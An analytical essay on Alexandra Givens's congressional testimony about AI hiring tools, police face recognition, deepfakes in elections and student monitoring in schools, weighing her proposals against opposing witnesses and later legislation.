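By 2026 her requests on employment had become more specific. She wanted employers to use AI in a decision only when it clearly measured the ability to perform essential job functions. Employers would have to tell workers what the tool assessed, which data it used and how to obtain a disability accommodation, and explain the basis of any adverse decision. Independent auditors would assess each tool's validity, its risks to civil rights, privacy and safety, and the available alternatives, both before and during use.

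The first of these would do the most to prevent cases like the German interview. A vendor that had to show how tone of voice predicts performance as a cashier would probably have to drop the measure. Explanations would help applicants correct mistakes if they were specific. An applicant told "the system counted a two-year gap in your work history against you" could mention a period of medical leave, but being told "the system found you less suitable" would be useless.

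In 2023 Givens had counted on federal agencies both to explain the law and to enforce it, but their help had since shrunk. The EEOC started an initiative on AI in 2021, then published guidance on disability discrimination in 2022 and on other employment discrimination in 2023. The Labor Department and the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise, also issued advice. Givens told the committee that these documents had disappeared from the agencies' websites in 2025. The statutes did not change, so an employer that relies on a discriminatory tool can still lose in court. But employers lost official advice on how to comply, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

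She preferred two newer measures to New York City's law. The No Robot Bosses Act (H.R. 6371), pending in the House when she testified, would require employers to disclose their automated decision systems, validate them and test them for compliance with civil rights law. A 2024 Colorado law requires transparency and testing in high-risk uses, including employment, but the state legislature had postponed its start to 30 June 2026 and was still arguing over changes. The law was also vulnerable to the president's campaign against state AI laws.

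### The case against new mandates

Republicans boycotted the 2023 hearing over Jordan Peterson's remote appearance, so nobody challenged Givens in person. The boycott had ended by that September, when five Republicans attended the committee's third AI hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023).

The conservative case entered the March record in writing. Thierer (2023) submitted *Statement for the Record on “Artificial Intelligence”* for the R Street Institute, a free-market research group. He argued that the United States leads in technology because entrepreneurs do not need permission to innovate. He noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American, and blamed data rules for Europe's weakness in the sector. But Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all dominant before the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, which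 weakens the comparison as evidence.

Thierer's more specific objection was that regulators should judge what a system does rather than how its makers designed it. He wrote that requiring companies to make AI perfectly transparent before release would bring endless delay and paperwork. Givens was not asking for perfect transparency, and she limited her mandates to high-risk uses. Judging outcomes also requires somebody to measure them, and only the employer or the vendor can compare thousands of results, because a rejected applicant sees only their own. A duty to test and report is therefore a way to judge systems by their outcomes, as Thierer wanted, although he is right that paperwork can become a substitute for doing so. He and Givens both praised the NIST framework and wanted agencies to use existing law, but they disagreed about whether voluntary standards were enough.

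Frazier (2026), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told the House committee that compliance costs fall disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms, and that laws written for today's AI will soon be obsolete. He wanted Congress to gather better data before regulating. On cost, Givens argued that bad tools already harm businesses through poor hires and legal risk. That answer is incomplete, because she also wanted testing wherever a tool is in use, and a firm with a dozen applicants can't afford much testing or produce meaningful statistics. It would be cheaper for vendors to pool results from many small customers and pay for the audit, with each employer checking only that the tool suits the job.

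Frazier's call for data has merit because nobody has a reliable count of hiring tools. He cited figures showing that only about 12% of large firms used AI, while Givens cited a 2024 survey in which most business leaders planned to use it in hiring by 2025. The surveys probably asked different questions. But Frazier wanted companies' reports to be anonymous and published only in aggregate. Such reports would help Congress follow trends, but they would not help an applicant find out why a particular employer turned her down.

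The two witnesses agreed more about what employers should measure. Frazier called degree requirements blunt proxies for skill, and Givens criticised tools that credit graduates with a better work ethic. Frazier proposed protecting employers from heightened legal liability if they relied in good faith on validated signals of skill that were job-related and "nondiscriminatory in design". To qualify, an employer would need to do much of the testing Givens asked for. But the phrase "in design" is a problem, because a tool with a neutral design can still produce a disparate impact.

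Committee leaders divided along similar lines in 2026. In *Opening Statement of Rep. Tim Walberg* (2026), the Republican chair warned against rushing into "sweeping new rules and regulations" and said that outdated labour laws made it harder for businesses to offer flexible work. In *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. “Bobby” Scott* (2026), Scott spoke for the Democrats about hiring tools biased against women and Black applicants, and about employers who track workers' trips to the bathroom. According to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers press for audits, transparency and civil‑rights protections as AI spreads* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, members repeatedly asked whether existing law requires continuing audits. Givens reportedly answered that enforcement depends on employers' liability, and that violations are hard to discover without transparency.

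The committee returned to the subject on 3 February, without Givens. ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on AI in the Workplace* (2026) reported that Democrats stressed job losses and misuse by employers, while Republicans focused on economic growth. Scott had said in January that employers used data to estimate the likelihood of union organising. Bradford Kelley, an employment lawyer who had held senior posts at the EEOC and the Labor Department, testified that he had never come across an employer using AI to suppress organising. He urged members to separate concrete harms from speculative fears. His experience is some evidence that the practice is rare, though employers who did this would have reason to hide it. That distinction between concrete and speculative harms does little to weaken Givens's case on hiring and benefits, which rests largely on court rulings, settlements and tests of actual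 products.

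## Limits on surveillance and deepfakes: police, elections and schools

Givens mostly asked for tests and notices for hiring software, which let an employer keep using a tool that passes. She wanted much tighter limits on face recognition. On 13 June 2023, she told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that police should need a judge's permission to use it and should never scan crowds with it. In the same statement, she warned against heavy restrictions on AI-generated images, including deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with software so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. For AI-generated images, she wanted the companies that build the software to disclose more about it.

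Givens treated police facial recognition and deepfakes differently because of who uses them and why. Police use state power when they search for a face, and someone may go to jail as a result. People who generate images are usually expressing something, and the First Amendment protects most expression, including much that is false. Congress can therefore restrict police searches far more easily than it can restrict generated images.

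### Two dangers of face recognition

In a typical search, police submit a photograph of an unknown suspect, and the software compares it with a database and returns the most similar faces. Givens cited Clearview AI, a company that claimed to have collected more than 20 billion photographs from the internet and had served over 3,000 American law enforcement agencies.

Givens argued that facial recognition is dangerous both when it fails and when it works. Police in Georgia stopped Randal Reid the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 and told him he was wanted for crimes in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, according to Bagchi's *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights*. The software had wrongly matched him to someone else, and he spent six days in jail. By 2023, at least five Black plaintiffs, including Reid, had sued over such arrests. Givens thought the known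 cases were a small share of the total because police often hide their use of the software. She may well be right, but that secrecy means nobody knows how often such arrests happen.

Some facial recognition errors come from the software. Studies have found that it misidentifies women and people of colour more often than white men. Other errors come from how police use it. Many agencies, including the FBI, set their systems to return several candidates even when none is a good match. Some officers alter the picture before they search. New York detectives who thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson. Poor lighting and bad camera angles also cause errors, and Givens expected these to continue even if developers removed all bias from the software.

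The second danger is that face recognition can do harm even when it is accurate. Givens's first example was Iran, where police sent text messages to people they had identified at protests, and officials planned to identify women who broke the dress code and block their bank accounts. She also cited police in several Florida cities who used face recognition in 2020 to catalogue peaceful Black Lives Matter protesters. In Baltimore, officers scanned the crowd at protests over the death of Freddie Gray and arrested people who had outstanding warrants for unrelated offences. The Baltimore police may have identified them all correctly. Accuracy tests cannot deal with this danger, because a more accurate program would only have made it easier to pick people out of a protest.

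### Her six rules for police

Givens asked Congress to enact six rules:

1. Police must get a warrant, based on probable cause that the person they want to identify committed a crime. She allowed exceptions, such as identifying victims.
2. They may use face recognition only to investigate serious offences. Federal law has limited wiretaps in a similar way for over 50 years.
3. They must tell people they arrest that they used it.
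4. They may not arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone.
5. They may not run untargeted scans, which try to identify everyone who passes a camera.
6. The software must pass independent tests in realistic conditions and be equally accurate for all demographic groups.

The warrant rule mainly addresses surveillance. Police could use a clear picture of a man robbing a shop to show a judge that he had probably committed a crime, but they could not do this with a picture of a peaceful march. The rule would do little for someone in Reid's position, because a judge could properly approve a search for the robber and the software could still return the wrong man. The fourth rule does protect him, provided that the further evidence is independent. If police show a witness a line-up containing the software's candidate, the witness may pick him because he looks like the robber, which is also why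 the software returned him.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false face-recognition match. His lawsuit was still pending when senators discussed it in January 2024, according to Medill's *Senators explore AI in criminal investigations and prosecutions* (2024). Detroit settled that June and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a face-recognition result, so a large police force can accept Givens's fourth rule.

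CDT's position went further than the six rules. Givens wrote in a footnote that CDT supported a moratorium on police use while lawmakers worked out proper safeguards, and that a moratorium would best protect civil liberties. She seems to have offered the rules as something Congress might actually pass.

Senators heard the case for police use of facial recognition at the January 2024 hearing. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, called the roughly 50% solve rate for murder investigations "astonishingly low", according to Biometric Update's *US Senators seek balance between facial recognition benefits, risks for investigations*. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cited police organisations that regard the software as an aid to investigators, not a replacement for them, and described a case in which it helped police catch a child abuser. A 2024 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights also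 acknowledged that the technology could help identify victims of human trafficking.

These are good reasons to oppose a moratorium, but much weaker reasons to oppose the six rules. Murder and child abuse are serious crimes, police with a picture of the offender could usually get a warrant, and Givens exempted the identification of victims. Police would lose some speed and the use of the software for minor offences. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many thefts the searches solve and how many innocent people they put under suspicion, and police secrecy makes both hard to count.

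Givens had endorsed the Facial Recognition Act (H.R. 9061), a House bill that contained many of these rules but expired at the end of the 2021–2022 Congress. More than a dozen states had passed their own limits by the time she testified, but Congress appears not to have enacted any of the six rules since. Biometric Update's *Congressional hearing reveals deep concerns about federal surveillance practices* shows that in 2025 advocates were still asking for a warrant requirement.

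### Why most alerts from a crowd scan can be wrong

To support the ban on untargeted scans, Givens wrote that pilot programmes had produced "false positives of 81 to 96 percent". The figures come from 2019 press reports on trials by the London police. They are the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by who were misidentified. The share of wrong alerts can be very high even when the software rarely makes a mistake about any one person.

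Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It gives 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 92% of its alerts are wrong. Most alerts are wrong because so few of the people scanned are wanted. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were wanted, the same software would give 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and only about 10% would be wrong.

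An officer who has heard only that the software is 99.9% accurate may treat an alert as proof rather than as a reason to look more closely.

The 2019 figures are now a weak argument against crowd scans. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, a rate about 300 times lower than in the example. Givens also wrote that even accurate scans of this kind would be "unacceptable dragnet surveillance", because they check the identity of everyone in the street to find a few suspects. Better software has made this the more important of her two arguments, but people who would gladly trade some anonymity for more arrests will not find it decisive.

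### Deepfakes, elections and free expression

Jennifer DeStefano told the hearing that scammers had used a deepfake of her 15-year-old daughter's voice to pretend they had kidnapped the girl, and had tried to extort $1 million. Givens focused on elections, where operatives had already used robocalls to mislead Black voters about postal voting and text messages to mislead voters in a 2022 Kansas referendum. Many people can spot such messages by their clumsy language or robotic voice, but generative AI lets senders write fluent messages and tailor them to each recipient. A fake video of a candidate could also appear in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time to refute it.

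Aleksander Madry, the MIT computer scientist on the panel, told Axios (2023) that the danger might be something less conspicuous, a Facebook "friend" that was really an AI agent and mixed political remarks into friendly conversation.

One possible remedy is to require provenance labels, data attached to an image that record who made it, when and where, and any later edits. Givens praised a voluntary labelling scheme, the Content Authenticity Initiative, as a way for newspapers and human rights groups to show that their pictures are genuine. But she thought a mandate would be "deeply problematic". Some people would not know about the labelling tools, could not afford them or would not want to use them. Others, such as someone who photographs police abuse under a repressive government, might be in danger if anyone traced the picture to them. A law that banned unlabelled images would suppress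 lawful speech by all these people. She also listed legitimate uses of altered images and sounds, including parody, making actors look younger, and a project that showed Western cities as if they had been bombed like those in Syria.

This is a strong argument against requiring everyone who posts a picture to say where it came from, but a weaker one against requiring AI companies to mark the images their systems generate. A mark that says only "made with AI" does not have to identify anyone, and the company would pay for it. People who intend to deceive could still remove the mark or use software that never adds one, and viewers may then trust unmarked fakes more. These problems could make the rule less effective, but they have little to do with free expression.

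Givens proposed four other steps:

1. Congress should impose the disclosure and testing duties that she had already proposed for developers of high-risk AI.
2. It should check whether existing laws cover the new harms, and fill any gaps. Prosecutors can already charge a scammer with fraud or extortion, however the scammer made the recording.
3. It should press companies to adopt good safety practices, with civil society groups taking part in the discussions. OpenAI said its image generator would not depict public figures, but reporters had found ways round the restriction.
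4. It should fund research on detecting deepfakes and help public bodies to expose them quickly.

The first step would do the least for elections, because a developer's report to a regulator does not stop a campaign operative from misusing the product. The most practical suggestion, under the fourth step, was to move official election websites to the ".gov" domain, which the government controls. CDT had found that only one in four used it. The rest used addresses such as ".com", which a fraudster can easily imitate. Moving them would be cheap, would restrict nobody's speech, and would help voters check any false message about voting, whether or not AI had produced it.

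Her second step raises the difficult legal question of whether the developer of an AI system is liable for what the system produces. Givens expected the answer to depend on the facts. If a user asks a chatbot to list a private person's crimes and publishes the list without caring whether it is true, the user looks responsible. If a chatbot invents dangerous medical advice in reply to an ordinary question, the developer is much more likely to be liable. She wanted the courts to work through such cases while Congress watched for gaps in the law.

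In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The ruling supports Givens's view that existing laws can apply to new technology, although the fine came long after the vote.

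Congress filled one gap with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. CDT had warned that platforms would also take down lawful material to be safe, much the same concern Givens had raised about labels. The act punishes a specific injury to an identifiable person, so it is easier to reconcile with free speech than a general rule about synthetic images. Congress appears to have passed no comparable law on deepfakes in elections.

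### How Ossoff and Blackburn responded

Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, had joined two House Democrats in December 2022 in asking the FBI how its use of face recognition affected First Amendment rights. His opening remarks ranged from phone scams to weapons of mass destruction, and also mentioned cancer diagnosis and new drugs, according to his office's *Sen. Ossoff Convenes Hearing on Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights* (2023). He later brought up a constituent's case, evidently Reid's, and called face recognition tools "hardly foolproof", according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023). When senators asked what Congress should do, Givens advised them to work with agencies that already had authority, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and to look for gaps.

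Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the senior Republican, talked mainly about China. In remarks her office published as *Blackburn Warns Of CCP's Use Of AI To Abuse Human Rights* (2023), she described how the Chinese government tracks Uyghur Muslims, partly with face recognition. She also warned that if the United States halted AI development or regulated it out of existence, China would take the lead. Givens had also cited China, but as a reason to restrict American police, which would set the United States apart from autocratic governments.

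Givens and Blackburn agreed about privacy. The next day, according to the Congressional Record, Blackburn told the Senate that Givens had called a national privacy law a foundation that should come before guardrails for AI. This was a selective use of her testimony, because in her written statement Givens asked Congress for urgent limits on face recognition, without making them wait for a privacy law. The order matters because Congress has still not passed a national privacy law.

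### Monitoring, chatbots and deepfakes in schools

By the time Givens testified to the House Education and Workforce Committee on 14 January 2026, some of the same problems had reached schools. Most public schools use software that scans what pupils search for, write and send, and alerts staff to signs of violence or self-harm. Her evidence came largely from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) report on surveys about the 2024–25 school year. The surveys covered 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of pupils in grades 6 to 12, and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. CDT described the samples as nationally representative. It had run the previous year's surveys online (CDT, *Out of Step*, 2025).

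Nine in ten teachers said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents knew their child's school did. Among the 716 teachers at monitoring schools, 39% said the monitoring continued outside school hours and 29% said it extended to students' personal devices. A quarter knew of a student whom police or a school officer had contacted because of something the monitoring software found, and 6% knew of one whom immigration officers had contacted.

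These last figures show that such contacts happen at more than a few schools, but not how many students the police contacted. Suppose every school has 1,000 students, and at a quarter of schools police contact one student and every teacher hears about it. Then 25% of teachers would know of a case, but police would have contacted only one student in 4,000. The true rate could also be higher, since one school may have many cases and teachers may not hear of them all. The answers also don't separate justified contacts from unjustified ones, so an officer's visit to a student planning suicide counts the same as a visit over a bad joke.

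As further evidence of harm, Givens cited interviews that CDT conducted in 2023, in which parents described police being alerted outside school hours about online activity that turned out to be allowed. About half of students at schools that monitored students online agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew someone was watching. Even accurate monitoring can have this effect, just as accurate face recognition can discourage people from protesting.

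Twelve percent of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, down slightly from 15% a year earlier. Many students can hear about the same image, so the share who are victims may be far smaller, though each may suffer badly. Givens pointed out that the figure was 21% in schools that used AI heavily. This doesn't show that classroom AI leads to deepfakes, because students who notice more AI around them may also hear more about its misuse.

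Givens was also worried about students' use of chatbots. 42% of students said that they or a friend had talked to AI for mental health support, and 19% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with it. These figures overstate how many students do this themselves, since several students could be reporting the same friend's relationship. But only 11% of teachers had received any guidance on what to do if a student's use of AI seemed harmful, which is a problem even if the behaviour is rarer than it looks.

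Givens found a clearer legal problem in special education. Federal law requires an individual plan for each eligible student with a disability, and 15% of licensed special education teachers said they had used AI to write one in full. She questioned whether such plans were truly individual.

### What she asked of schools and Congress

Givens wanted schools to:

- adopt policies on sexual deepfakes that cover reporting, privacy and support for victims as well as punishment;
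- train teachers and students in the risks of AI, and not only in how to write prompts;
- consult parents on whether and how to use it;
- check that new tools comply with privacy and civil rights law.

She asked Congress to make sure the Department of Education, which had lost many staff, still enforced those laws. She also wanted privacy conditions attached to federal AI grants and renewed funding for a cybersecurity service that schools had relied on. She said companies should publish more about their products. CDT had examined over 100 educational AI tools and found little public information about whether anyone had tested them.

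Only 21% of teachers said their school had shared a policy on sexual deepfakes, so the first request met an obvious need. But CDT's survey results complicate her emphasis on prevention and support, because 80% of students thought criminal penalties would be effective in stopping their peers from sharing such images, while 65% said the same of school discussions about the harm to victims. Students may be wrong about what deters their peers, but a school that played down punishment would be going against what most of them think works.

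The larger omission is a limit on student monitoring. Givens asked for transparency, training and compliance with existing law, but not for a ban on monitoring students' own devices or monitoring students after hours. Her argument about face recognition would support such limits, because a clear privacy notice does not make a student freer to write when she knows that software scans everything she writes. Schools have a duty to protect children that police do not have towards marchers, and this may justify some monitoring on school equipment during school hours. That duty less clearly justifies monitoring a student's own phone at night.

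### The schools debate in 2026

Committee members differed more over how fast to move than over whether schools should use AI. Tim Walberg, the Republican chair, said many education policies came from a different era and that the aim should be to help schools keep pace, as WSJM's *Walberg leads hearing on AI in Washington* (2026) reported. For the Democrats, Scott said researchers had had little time to study AI's effects and urged caution where those effects might last, such as in schools.

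Another Republican, Glenn Thompson of Pennsylvania, asked how career and technical courses were using AI. Adeel Khan, the founder of MagicSchool AI and a former special education teacher, answered that teachers who came from industry could use it to create lesson plans and materials that had not existed before. The Council for Exceptional Children's *House Hearing Considers Building an AI-Ready America* reported that he wanted shared standards and safe tools, a position close to Givens's. But he spoke for a company that sells such tools, and shared standards could be voluntary.

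The account by ACTE, an association for career and technical education, describes much discussion of the skills students will need for future jobs but doesn't mention monitoring or deepfakes. ACTE's own interests may partly explain this emphasis. But the hearing's title was also about how schools could prepare students to use AI, while Givens's evidence was mostly about what happens to students when schools and other students use AI on them.
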